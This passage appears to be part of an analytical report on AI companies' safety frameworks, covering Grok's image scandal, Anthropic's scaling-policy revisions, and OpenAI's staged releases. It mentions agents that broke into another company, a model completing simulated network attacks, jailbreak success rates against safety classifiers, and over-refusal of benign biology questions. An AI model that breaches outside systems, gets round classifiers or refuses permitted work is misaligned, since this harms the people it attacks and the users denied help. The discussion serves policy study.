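Google was also late to publish its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro that spring, though it had not abandoned its content rules. xAI's late card therefore does not show that being relaxed about insults made the company careless about weapons. A later version of Grok was also the best at judging risk in Weidener and Brkić's biology tests, so xAI's models may have separated reputational from catastrophic risk better than its documentation did.

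### The sexualised images

Grok's image tools were as permissive as its conversation. TechSpot contrasted Grok, known for its "Spicy mode" and looser limits, with ChatGPT. Around the new year of 2026, X users found they could reply to a woman's photograph and have Grok publish a version showing her in a bikini or less. They did this on a huge scale, and some of the pictures were of children.

Google's researchers had feared this kind of abuse when they kept Imagen private. X made the abuse worse by posting the generated image publicly beneath the woman's own photograph.

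On 9 January xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. A spokesman for the British prime minister complained that this turned making unlawful images into a premium service. Musk accused the British government of looking for an excuse to censor. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January, California's attorney general opened one of xAI two days later, and the European Commission followed on 26 January. In mid-January, xAI said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people on X to put them in revealing clothing.

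xAI thus tightened a content rule within about two weeks, once governments threatened penalties. The antisemitic posts had brought an apology and new instructions but no comparable pressure from so many regulators at once. As with Meta's rule on romantic chats with children, fear for the institution protected people late.

The scandal may also have affected OpenAI. Two months later, the website Thurrott mentioned Grok's pictures in its report on the end of ChatGPT's adult mode. The connection is Thurrott's own, but an investor who had just watched several governments pursue xAI would have had good reason to ask what OpenAI stood to gain from erotica.

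### What differed between the two companies

OpenAI's record is more consistent than xAI's with a separation between reputational caution and catastrophic-risk caution. OpenAI loosened its rules on political speech in February 2025, then applied stricter safeguards to ChatGPT agent, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-6 Astra as their measured capabilities rose. The removal of persuasion and the clause on rivals point the other way, but OpenAI still restricted Astra and shelved its successor. xAI has no comparable public record of holding back a model because of a severe risk, and its firmest restriction came after a scandal over ordinary harm.

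OpenAI had a framework, a review group and more than a year's practice in using them before it relaxed the Model Spec, so the people who assessed weapons risks did not depend on the content rules for their authority. xAI began with loose content rules and wrote its framework afterwards. It is therefore a poor test of spillover, because it showed little catastrophic-risk caution to begin with and has no earlier, stricter period to measure a decline against.

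The two companies also had different accidents. In OpenAI's worst one, agents broke into another company, and OpenAI responded by improving containment. xAI's worst involved slurs and degrading pictures, so it changed instructions and image rules. Each company may have just fixed whatever had most recently embarrassed it. If so, OpenAI looks more careful about catastrophe partly because its models had come closer to causing one.

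Any of several other factors could explain the difference between OpenAI and xAI, even if content rules had nothing to do with it. xAI was younger and trying to catch up, so a six-week delay for a system card would have set it back relatively more. Musk controlled xAI and could overrule anyone in it, while OpenAI's executives had to contend with a board committee, Microsoft as a large investor, and years of public argument about safety. OpenAI also published much more about its decisions, and xAI may have held models back without telling anyone. Comparing only two companies can't isolate the effect of any one factor.

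## Anthropic's catastrophic-risk commitments under competition

Anthropic is a clearer test of how competition affects catastrophic-risk caution. Dario Amodei and six other senior staff left OpenAI in late 2020 and founded the company in early 2021. Amodei had grown worried that market incentives could undermine the safety of powerful AI. Anthropic's best-known commitments have always concerned mass casualties and loss of control, and it has no history like Google's of keeping a chatbot private for fear of what it might say. If those commitments weakened, public impatience with overly strict limits on what chatbots say is unlikely to be the main reason.

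### The decision to withhold Claude in 2022

In the summer of 2022 Anthropic had about 50 employees and had just finished training the first version of its chatbot, Claude. Amodei, the chief executive, decided not to release it and had staff continue testing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. Perrigo (2024) reported in a *Time* profile, *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company Betting That Safety Can Be a Winning Strategy*, that Amodei wanted to avoid setting off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems.

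Amodei has told the story several times since, with small differences. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he said the delay lasted about six months and that Anthropic was also unsure whether the model was safe. On a podcast in February 2026, he said an arms race would have left too little time to build such systems safely, NDTV reported. He also called the decision "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026).

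This was an unusual kind of catastrophic-risk caution because Amodei feared that other companies would start a race once they saw the first Claude, more than he feared the model itself. A year later Anthropic judged that Claude 2, a more advanced version, did not yet appear to pose a significant risk of catastrophe, and the first Claude was presumably no more dangerous.

Restraint based on the fear of starting a race is fragile, because that fear stops being a reason to wait once someone else starts one. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT came out. OpenAI had already removed most of the benefit of waiting, so Anthropic could go ahead without first deciding that its fears were unfounded.

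Amodei told Perrigo that he suspected the decision "was the right thing to do", but that it was "not totally clear-cut". The race began anyway, and Perrigo thought the decision had probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. That estimate depends on hindsight, since almost nobody in the summer of 2022 expected a chatbot to become so popular so quickly. Many people who worked on AI safety took the decision as proof that Anthropic would put safety before money, so they trusted Amodei's warnings more than those of his competitors.

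All these accounts come from Amodei and date from after the release of ChatGPT, which made a little-known delay famous as a sacrifice. With 50 people, the company may also have had practical reasons not to serve millions of users. But the delay did happen, and for years Amodei has given the same main reason for it.

Amodei compared his position to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players would both do better by cooperating, but each gains by betraying the other. Two AI companies might both prefer that both be careful, but a company that is careful alone loses customers without stopping the race. He said he wanted to change the incentives so that companies no longer faced this choice, and Anthropic made its next commitment for that purpose.

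### The promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety framework from any developer, in September 2023. In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) defined a catastrophe as harm such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that an AI model directly caused. It treated more ordinary harms, such as misinformation, bias and toxicity, as separate work.

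The policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. ASL-2 covered the models of the time. A model would need the stricter ASL-3 safeguards if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. These safeguards included protecting the model's weights from theft and having outside experts try to get dangerous help from the model. Anthropic promised to pause training, delay release, or both if its models advanced faster than its safeguards.

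To make this workable, Anthropic had to detect danger in advance, so it planned to test models every time their "effective compute", meaning training computation adjusted for better methods, grew fourfold. The tests were supposed to give a warning when a model had a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. A model just below the warning point at one test could grow only about fourfold before the next, so it would still be below the dangerous level. After a warning, Anthropic would stop training unless the security for the next safety level was ready. However, the factor of six was an aim, and Anthropic admitted that nobody could put a firm upper limit on what a model could do.

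In a footnote, Anthropic said it would measure a model's danger against what people could do without advanced AI, and would not include other companies' language models in that baseline. If a rival's model posed a catastrophic risk, that would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to pose one too. Anthropic would loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing recklessly towards disaster, and only in consultation with governments. It also committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause.

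Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which welcomed the British government's interest in such policies, described the pause as "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the document.

Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute told Perrigo in 2024 that the process Anthropic and its competitors had set up "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive". He wanted governments to set the thresholds.

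### How rivals entered the policy

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an assessment by Williams and Freund of GovAI, Anthropic first weakened the footnote on rivals in October 2024. The second version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic kept this clause in version 2.2 of May 2025, reasoning that its own contribution to the danger would be small in that situation. If Anthropic lowered its safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. OpenAI adopted a similar clause in 2025.

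The policy still influenced releases. Bloomberg Businessweek reported that in February 2025, days before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, senior safety staff warned Amodei that the model could help people create biological weapons if it lacked the right safeguards. Anthropic released it later that month under its ordinary ASL-2 safeguards. In May the company applied ASL-3 for the first time, to Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. By then some observers thought Anthropic was retreating, and one essay from that month was titled *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. It set capability thresholds beyond ASL-3, but Williams and Freund note that it never clearly defined the ASL-4 safeguards.

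Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The earlier commitment to keep risk acceptable regardless of competitors moved into the second group.

| Version | If safeguards were not ready | How rivals affected the promise |
|---|---|---|
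| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause training or delay release | Their dangerous models were no excuse, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Use temporary measures, or else withdraw the model and pause training | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Keep existing safeguards, with no general promise to pause | Anthropic would delay only if it had a clear lead or if its rivals were careful too |

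The last row applies to models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs.

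Neither condition covers a close race against at least one careless rival, so Anthropic has not promised to delay in the situation where competition pushes hardest against caution. The company also conceded that it would often lack the information to tell which situation it was in. Because both conditions require strong or clear evidence, this uncertainty will tend to make a pause less likely.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. It committed to maintain ASL-3 protection against help with chemical and biological weapons, and to publish a Risk Report every three to six months covering its public models and the riskier internal ones. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors, must approve the report. The company also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list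 of nonbinding goals on which it grades itself. It revised the policy four more times by July 2026, and version 3.4 still includes an appendix on competitors.

### Did competition alone cause the change?

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it made no sense to make promises alone "if competitors are blazing ahead" (Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down by itself without regulation.

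In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave a longer explanation. It had expected its models to cross its thresholds at clear moments that would alert other companies and governments. But the models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, and it could not show that the risk was high either, even with a long laboratory trial. Governments had meanwhile turned towards growth and competitiveness. It might also be impossible for one company to build the safeguards for later levels. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that it was not currently possible to stop the most capable state hackers from stealing a model's weights.

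Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewriting, gave a different emphasis. He wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the revision mainly corrected design flaws, and that the lack of regulation was not new. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the later thresholds would have obliged Anthropic to stop or slow down, so he had felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that its models had not crossed them. He did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. But a rule that gives a company a reason not to admit danger is badly designed, whatever its rivals are doing.

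Most of these other reasons for giving up the promise depend on competition, however. If Anthropic had no rivals, it could wait for a better test when one was ambiguous, and wait for unsolved security problems to be solved. Waiting would still cost money, but it would not let a less careful company take the lead. Risk assessors would also face less of the pressure Karnofsky described, because a pause would do the company less damage.

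Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, also disputed that Anthropic had given up much of a promise. He wrote that getting careful companies to stop while others continued was never part of the plan. If so, some of the policy's designers had always intended the limit that competition exposed in 2026. This is hard to reconcile with version 1.0, in which Anthropic ruled out using rivals' models as an excuse and planned its finances around a pause, so readers had good reason to take the company at its word.

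Anthropic wrote that it feared stopping while careless rivals overtook it, but that this had not yet happened. It gave up the promise in anticipation of competition, before the promise had required a long halt, so we can't tell whether Anthropic would have kept it.

Neither Anthropic nor Karnofsky cited overly prudish chatbots as a reason for version 3.0, and the spillover hypothesis is not needed to explain it. Karnofsky's concern about backlash comes closest to that hypothesis. He feared that burdensome rules with small benefits would make people dislike safety generally, and that a lone pause would look like "crying wolf". But he was referring to Anthropic's own rules on catastrophic risk, so the loss of credibility would start with those rules and not with content filters. The hypothesis could still apply indirectly through politics, because anger about "woke" AI contributed to the hostile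 climate that Anthropic described, though the company itself attributed that climate to competitiveness and economic growth.

### What critics made of version 3.0

Williams and Freund first reacted badly to the loss of the pause commitment but became more positive as they studied the details. They still thought Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a public promise to pause would have attracted scrutiny and perhaps regulators, while publishing a report that describes a high risk and defends the release will cause less alarm.

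They also disagreed with Karnofsky about how outsiders would see a pause. He expected it to seem like a false alarm, because the evidence of danger would be too weak to convince anyone. They thought it would be a credible signal and could have prompted others to act, since companies do not usually give up revenue without a good reason. Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger probably depends on the evidence the company could publish. A pause after a successful attack would persuade more people than one after an ambiguous biology test.

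They accepted Anthropic's case that honesty about its limits was better than a promise it would not keep. If Anthropic had left the promise in place and then used its escape clause, it would have had a reason to play down how much danger its own model added. But they argued that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for it. Anthropic could also have promised a minimum budget or number of staff for its safety goals, regardless of what its rivals did. Other companies had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and might copy the weaker promise without the new reports.

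Both accounts treat embarrassment as part of how the policy works. Karnofsky wrote that the policy was meant from the start to make a company work hard to avoid falling short of its own public standard. Concern for reputation can therefore support catastrophic-risk caution, provided the company has tied its reputation to the right standard, but Anthropic made one kind of failure less embarrassing when it dropped its commitment to pause.

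### Classifiers aimed only at weapons

The safeguard Anthropic kept shows that developers can separate the two cautions technically. To meet the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic built classifiers, smaller models that monitor a conversation alongside Claude. One checks what the user writes, and another checks Claude's answer as it appears and can stop it partway through. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects, so they would learn, for instance, to allow ordinary chemistry but block help with chemical weapons.

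Anthropic's researchers published results for these "Constitutional Classifiers" in early 2025 and for a cheaper design in January 2026:

| Measure | Early 2025 version | January 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless traffic refused | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | About 0.05% |
| Extra computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |

By Anthropic's own figures, attempts to get forbidden information from Claude in the 2025 tests succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. The test used 10,000 computer-generated attempts, so it does not show how often a skilled and patient person would succeed.

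The classifiers do not address slurs, sexual content or political bias, so Anthropic could change either the classifiers or Claude's politeness without affecting the other. Reputational caution and catastrophic-risk caution are harder to separate when the model itself is trained to refuse.

The classifiers also affect users less, on average, than complaints about over-refusal might suggest. The 2025 version refused an extra 0.38 percentage points of harmless requests, or about one in 263, and the later version 0.05%, or one in 2,000. But these refusals may be concentrated in a few fields. If 1% of harmless requests concerned biology or chemistry and all the refusals fell on them, the 2025 version would refuse 38% of those requests and the later version 5%. These shares are invented, but they show how a company can report a very low refusal rate while many biologists are annoyed. In Weidener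 and Brkić's tests, Claude Opus 4.7 refused many benign biology questions, which is consistent with this pattern, although the tests did not isolate the effect of the classifiers.

Karnofsky also described the work that the classifiers created for staff in many departments, who had to fit them into products, handle complaints about false alarms, decide which customers deserved exemptions and make sure that partners who sell access to Claude ran the same checks. He did not think Anthropic would have done all this without something like the policy, though he was unsure that it was worth so much effort. Anthropic called the overall cost of ASL-3 reasonable, and competition had not made it abandon the classifiers.

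### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, six weeks after version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to offer to the public. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic gave it to about a dozen large companies and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The aim was for them to find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

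That September, OpenAI and Google restricted GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon in much the same way. Fear of embarrassing output is a poor explanation for this restriction, as it is for theirs.

Anthropic's framework does not appear to have required the restriction. Version 2.2 listed cyberattacks as a risk under assessment and mentioned limited access as a possible response. Version 3.0 set no threshold for cyberattacks, and Williams and Freund noted that Anthropic had not explained why. They guessed that the company no longer thought such attacks likely to be catastrophic.

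Anthropic held back its strongest model although no rule required it to, which suggests that its leaders cared about the risk, or at least about the consequences of being blamed for it. But a safeguard that depends on their judgement can disappear when their judgement changes. The framework had failed to anticipate the danger that led Anthropic to keep a finished model from the public for the first time since 2022.

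### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei returned to the problem of acting alone in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026). He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate internationally. Of these proposals, Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

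This follows the logic of version 3.0, in which Anthropic does by itself what does not slow it down much and asks others to join it in the rest. An evaluator working inside Anthropic could also address one of Williams and Freund's main complaints, that the company sets its own goals and assesses its own work. The commitment's value depends on whether the evaluators can publish their findings and whether anyone has to take them into account.

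Amodei's position on competitors had also become more hopeful than Karnofsky's. In February Karnofsky had denied that the industry was in a prisoner's dilemma, arguing that some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. Coordination works only with rivals who would prefer that everyone slow down. Altman's reply suggests that OpenAI might be such a rival, but agreeing to admit evaluators is a much smaller commitment than agreeing to slow down.

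### Are the warnings marketing?

Critics have accused OpenAI of using warnings about its products as marketing, because calling a product dangerous also implies that it is powerful. The same accusation could easily be made against Anthropic. Its policy chief, Jack Clark, told Perrigo that the company's essential bet was to show "that a safer technology makes more money". Some critics also suspected that Anthropic wanted regulation because large companies could bear it more easily than small ones, but Amodei flatly denied this.

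Fortune reported in 2025 that Anthropic had by some measures passed OpenAI and Google in sales to companies, and that its revenue was on course to grow more than tenfold in a year. This growth shows that warnings about catastrophe haven't scared customers away, but not that they help sell software, since businesses may have bought Claude because it was good at their work.

The warnings about Mythos Preview appear to have been more than advertising. Independent tests by the UK AI Security Institute support the claim that the model was a real advance in hacking ability, though not every claim about what attackers would do with it. The institute tested the model in April and found that it completed 73% of expert-level hacking exercises. No model could complete any at that level before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a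 corporate network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute cautioned that the simulation had no active defenders, so the result did not show that the model could break into a well-protected company. The British government had an agreement to use Anthropic's models in public services, but the institute had little to gain from exaggerating.

Anthropic's statements about biology fit the charge of selling fear less well. The company wrote that the evidence on whether its models could help people make biological weapons was ambiguous, and that this had weakened its case for action by others.

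The cost of the Mythos restriction is harder to use as evidence. Anthropic gave up public sales of its best model but has not said how much revenue they would have brought in. The restriction drew enormous attention. A large model is also expensive to run, so a company short of computing power might have rationed it anyway. Anthropic still raised $65 billion in 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion and filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. It also had other Claude models to sell, whereas in 2022 it had withheld its only product.

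## Whether the loss of one caution weakened the other

Discrediting reputational caution does not appear to have weakened catastrophic-risk caution. Five leading developers published their first frontier safety frameworks in the years after ChatGPT's success, when any weakening should have appeared.

| Developer | First framework | Months after ChatGPT | Its content limits by then |
|---|---|---|---|
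| Anthropic | September 2023 | 10 | No known retreat |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 13 | Still in place; OpenAI loosened them in February 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 18 | Google had launched Bard against its reviewers' advice |
| Meta | February 2025 | 26 | Meta's leaders had blamed them for boring chatbots |
| xAI | August 2025, after a draft in February | 33 | Few from the start |

All five companies wrote their frameworks after ChatGPT had made the old restraint at Google and Meta look foolish. But only Google and Meta had retreated from reputational caution before writing theirs. OpenAI loosened its content rules 14 months after writing its framework, and Anthropic and xAI had no comparable retreat. The table therefore contains two cases of a company losing reputational caution and then adopting rules for catastrophic risk.

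Governments also influenced the dates. The companies that made the Seoul promise in May 2024 had agreed to publish their frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Meta published its framework that month, and xAI published a draft. The sequence fits separation better than a simple version of spillover, but some companies may have published more because of the diplomatic deadline than out of their own concern.

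### What a published framework leaves open

A company can publish a framework without being careful. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven outside experts graded nine developers, found that some frameworks lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear rules about who decides. According to the index, xAI had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision.

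Some frameworks did change what companies released, even though the changes cost money and annoyed some customers. Anthropic built classifiers to meet its own standard, and OpenAI added safeguards to ChatGPT agent because of a rating under its framework.

It is harder to answer the objection that a stronger framework might have formed if people had not come to associate caution with prudishness, because nobody can observe what companies would have written in that case. The danger was also growing. Google's Meena could barely hold a conversation in 2020, and by 2026 OpenAI's models could break into another company. In Shavell's model of accidents, the right level of care rises with the probability and size of the loss. A developer could therefore spend more on safety every year and still fall further short of the right level of care. The frameworks show that catastrophic-risk caution grew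 from almost nothing, but not that it grew enough.

Pledges that companies later withdrew are more informative. The Future of Life Institute's Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached specified danger levels. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the Index's reviewers, said companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The Index used evidence up to 3 June 2026, so his judgement came before OpenAI and Google restricted their strongest models that September.

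These companies made their promises after reputational caution had lost its standing at Google and Meta. That loss did not stop them from making the promises, so it is unlikely to be why they broke them a year or two later. Competition is a more likely reason, since several of their documents contain clauses about what rivals do. Reputational caution was discredited again in the meantime, with Gemini's historical pictures in 2024 and the political campaign against "woke" AI in 2025. This may have contributed, but none of the companies is known to have cited it as a reason for weakening a pledge.

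### What tornado warnings show about false alarms

Paul Christiano's warning about chatbots that refused too much relied on a familiar idea: people who hear too many needless warnings stop heeding the necessary ones. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. They have studied it closely for tornadoes in the United States, where about three-quarters of warnings are false alarms. The National Weather Service measures the problem with a false-alarm ratio,

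*false alarms ÷ (false alarms + hits)*,

where a hit is a warning that a tornado bears out.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12 to 29% higher and expected injuries were 14 to 32% higher. The result held when the researchers measured the ratio over different areas and periods. They also estimated that a fall in the national ratio over the study period had reduced deaths by 4 to 11%.

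Counting deaths does not rely on people to remember or report what they did, but it also does not show whether they died because they had ignored a warning. The researchers allowed for differences such as tornado intensity and the length of advance warning, but areas with many false alarms might still be more dangerous in some unmeasured way.

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed residents of counties that had received tornado warnings, within a month of each event. People in counties with a higher official false-alarm ratio were less likely to have taken protective action, with the odds falling by about 2% for each additional percentage point in the ratio. Yet most people hadn't noticed the false alarms. When asked how frequent they were on a scale from one to ten, 64.8% answered one or two, and the official ratio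 did not predict their answers once the researchers controlled for other factors. It is unclear how false alarms could have made people complacent if they did not know about them. The researchers urged caution about the result.

A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no such effect in four surveys of 4,162 adults in twelve southeastern states. Neither the official false-alarm ratio in a county nor the number of warnings predicted whether people said they had taken protective action. On average, respondents thought 39% of warnings were false alarms, while the real figure in their counties was close to 88%. Those who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to report having acted. After a false alarm, 44.3% expected to be more critical of future warnings, but 57.9% expected to be more likely to listen and follow directions.

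Respondents may have given flattering answers, since people like to think they would behave sensibly. The study also had limited power to detect an effect of the official ratio, because false alarms were very common almost everywhere in the sample. About 30% of participants lived in counties where every tornado warning over five years had been false. Still, Lim and colleagues cite an experiment in which fewer false alarms did not significantly improve compliance with winter weather warnings, and Trainor and colleagues list studies of hurricanes and floods that also found no cry-wolf effect.

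The research makes a cry-wolf effect plausible but far from automatic. The tornado studies do not support the assumption that a few needless warnings will destroy trust.

### Was the warning about offensive text false?

Companies' fears about their models also differ from false tornado warnings because the offensive and inaccurate output they feared did appear. BlenderBot repeated antisemitic tropes and Bard invented facts. At most, the companies were wrong about how much the public would mind, which has no bearing on whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

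Still, many people may judge whoever gives the warnings rather than each danger separately. In the interviews by Trainor and colleagues, 35.2% of respondents defined a false alarm as a warning given without good reason, and a few thought that the forecasters were lying. Lim and colleagues also describe research by Ripberger and others, which found that false alarms and missed tornadoes reduced people's trust in the National Weather Service and their intention to respond to future tornadoes. Distrust of a forecaster could affect warnings about floods as well as tornadoes, and distrust of an AI company could likewise spread from its content rules to its warnings about weapons. This is the tornado research's best support for spillover, but none of these studies tested whether false alarms about one danger made people ignore warnings about another.

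Safeguards against catastrophe can also produce false alarms. Anthropic's improved classifiers refuse about 0.05% of harmless requests. Suppose that one request in 100,000 would help somebody build a weapon, and that the classifiers catch every one. For each dangerous request they refused, they would also refuse about 50 harmless ones, so about 98% of their refusals would be false alarms. The share of dangerous requests is invented, but any safeguard against a very rare event will face the same problem. Karnofsky feared that burdensome rules on catastrophic risk could discredit safety by themselves, and a false-alarm rate this high shows how that might happen.

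### GPT-2

OpenAI's language model GPT-2 is a closer test than Google's and Meta's chatbots because OpenAI said it feared how others would use the model. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and could continue a short prompt with several paragraphs of plausible text. OpenAI announced the model in February 2019 but published only a much smaller version, warning that people could use the full one to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing.

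These are ordinary harms, so this was not catastrophic-risk caution. But a warning about deliberate misuse resembles a warning about weapons more closely than a worry about slurs does. Ordinary misuse and weapons misuse can both happen without the model malfunctioning, and the victims may never learn which model the wrongdoer used.

Headlines described GPT-2 as too dangerous to release, and many researchers mocked OpenAI's decision to withhold the full model. Some accused OpenAI of seeking publicity, while others complained that they could not check its results. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two computer science graduates had already published their own copy.

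It isn't clear that OpenAI's warning was false. Lim and colleagues explain that the National Weather Service counts a tornado warning as false if the tornado arrives at a different time from the one predicted. OpenAI's warning failed by that rule, but it may have been early more than wrong, since later models did make it cheap to produce spam and fake news. The delay may also have prevented some misuse, which would help explain why OpenAI found so little. To the public, though, no harm seemed to follow the warning.

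OpenAI became more restrictive with the models that followed GPT-2, the opposite of what we would expect if mockery had weakened its caution. In 2020 it kept the weights of GPT-3 on its own servers, and it made people join a waiting list for access until November 2021. With GPT-4 in 2023 it also withheld the model's size and training methods, citing both competition and safety. It did not publish the weights of another language model until August 2025. Before that release, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that even that version fell short of its "High" threshold.

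OpenAI continued to stage access to its models in 2026. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" at the request of the US government, which wanted time to assess the model. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. That September, it restricted GPT-6 Astra's full hacking abilities on its own initiative.

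Commercial interest explains part of this history. In July 2019, during GPT-2's staged release, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, which gave OpenAI a reason to sell access to its models instead of giving away the weights. The later restrictions are therefore not evidence that OpenAI's staff took misuse as seriously as before, but they do show that being mocked for one warning did not push the company towards openness, which would have been the easiest way to satisfy its critics.

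OpenAI lost some credibility over GPT-2. In 2022 the critic of "safety theater" was still using it as an example, and online commenters dismissed OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026 as marketing. Yet the American government took the possible dangers of GPT-5.6 seriously enough to intervene before its release. A developer can evidently keep restricting models after losing credibility with part of its audience, especially when officials can test the models themselves.

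### Do warnings about extinction reduce concern about present harms?

Researchers who study discrimination and misinformation have long feared an effect in the other direction, in which talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. All participants in the first and third were American, and half the participants in the second were British.

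Some participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Participants then rated risks. In the third experiment, they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how much it would matter.

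The headlines about extinction did raise concern about extinction. On a five-point scale, participants rated AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe 0.28 points higher in the first experiment and 0.25 points higher in the third. The effects on immediate harms were less consistent:

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them, out of 5 | +0.18 (first experiment) | +0.12, not significant after adjustment |
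| Their likelihood, out of 10 | +0.36 (second experiment), not significant after adjustment | +0.07, not significant |
| Their impact if they occurred, out of 10 | −0.42 (second experiment), *p* = 0.051 after adjustment | +0.11, not significant |

The adjustment matters because the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests a few will look significant by chance. The fall of 0.42 points in perceived impact fits the distraction theory and only just missed the usual 0.05 cutoff for significance, but it did not recur in the larger third experiment. "No consistent evidence of distraction" is therefore a better description of the findings than the flat denial in the paper's title. In every group of the third experiment, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

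The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* used this result to support a general presumption that claims of distraction are false. The experiment doesn't justify so broad a presumption, because a person filling in a survey can raise one rating without lowering another, while a ministry with one team of inspectors has to choose where to send them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the experiment counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Britain's AI Security Institute did drop its work on bias while continuing to test for weapons, though the government's reasons were political and had little to do with a shortage of concern.

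Companies don't seem to have traded one worry for the other. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) notes that recent corporate communications show strong concern about immediate harms that affect a company's brand. It also questions whether warnings about extinction caused the surge of investment in AI, since ChatGPT could have caused both. This explanation concerns a different pair of trends, but it illustrates how easily ChatGPT's success can make one trend look like the cause of another.

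None of this tests spillover directly, because the participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments who read about immediate harms did not see anyone ridicule the warnings. A direct test would show some participants silly refusals by a company's chatbot, then ask all participants how much they believed the same company's warning about biological weapons and whether they would support delaying its next model. The experiment would be cheap, but it would measure public opinion and not what executives do.

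### Companies' grades on both kinds of harm

The July 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, the latest, makes it possible to check whether companies that do well on ordinary harms also do well on catastrophic ones. Future of Life Institute reports separate grades for "current harms" and "existential safety". Here they are with ranks, where tied companies share the average of the places they occupy:

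| Company | Current harms | Rank | Existential safety | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | 1 | D+ | 1.5 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.5 | D+ | 1.5 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.5 | D | 3 |
| Z.ai | C- | 4.5 | F | 6.5 |
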